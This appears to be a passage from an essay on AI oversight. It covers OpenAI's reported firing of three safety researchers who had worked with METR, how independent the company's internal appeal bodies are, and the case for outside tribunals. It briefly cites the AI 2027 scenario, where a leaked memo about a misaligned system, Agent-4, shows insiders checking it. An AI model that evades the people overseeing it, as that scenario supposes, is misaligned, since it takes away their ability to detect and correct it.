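The researchers answered in an open letter on October 8. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The next day OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

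Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping some things confidential, since a careless employee could help a thief or a hostile government. The researchers could also have broken a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, in which case both accounts could be partly true. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the researchers, judged them and carried out the penalty. Even if its account is completely accurate, employees who couldn't see the evidence would have reason to be more careful about what they told METR.

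The three researchers feared that this was already happening. They addressed their letter to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder describes this committee as an independent body that reports to the company's board, and says a university professor chaired it when OpenAI set it up. It is more independent than a manager, but it is still part of OpenAI. An outside tribunal that could read the confidential messages and reinstate people would be a much better place to appeal. The law would also have to specify whether an evaluator invited by the company, such as METR, counted as an appropriate authority.

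Employees can have great power together, but they may not use it to restrain their bosses. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. By getting him back, they defeated the board, the only people inside the company with the formal power to remove its chief executive. Similarly, in AI 2027, employees' protests save OpenBrain's chief executive from the White House.

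A few well-informed people can be a better check than a large crowd, as the leaked memo about Agent-4 shows, but they are much easier to remove. OpenBrain has only about ten experienced alignment researchers inside its secret project, so dismissing three would remove nearly a third of the people most able to recognize that something was wrong.
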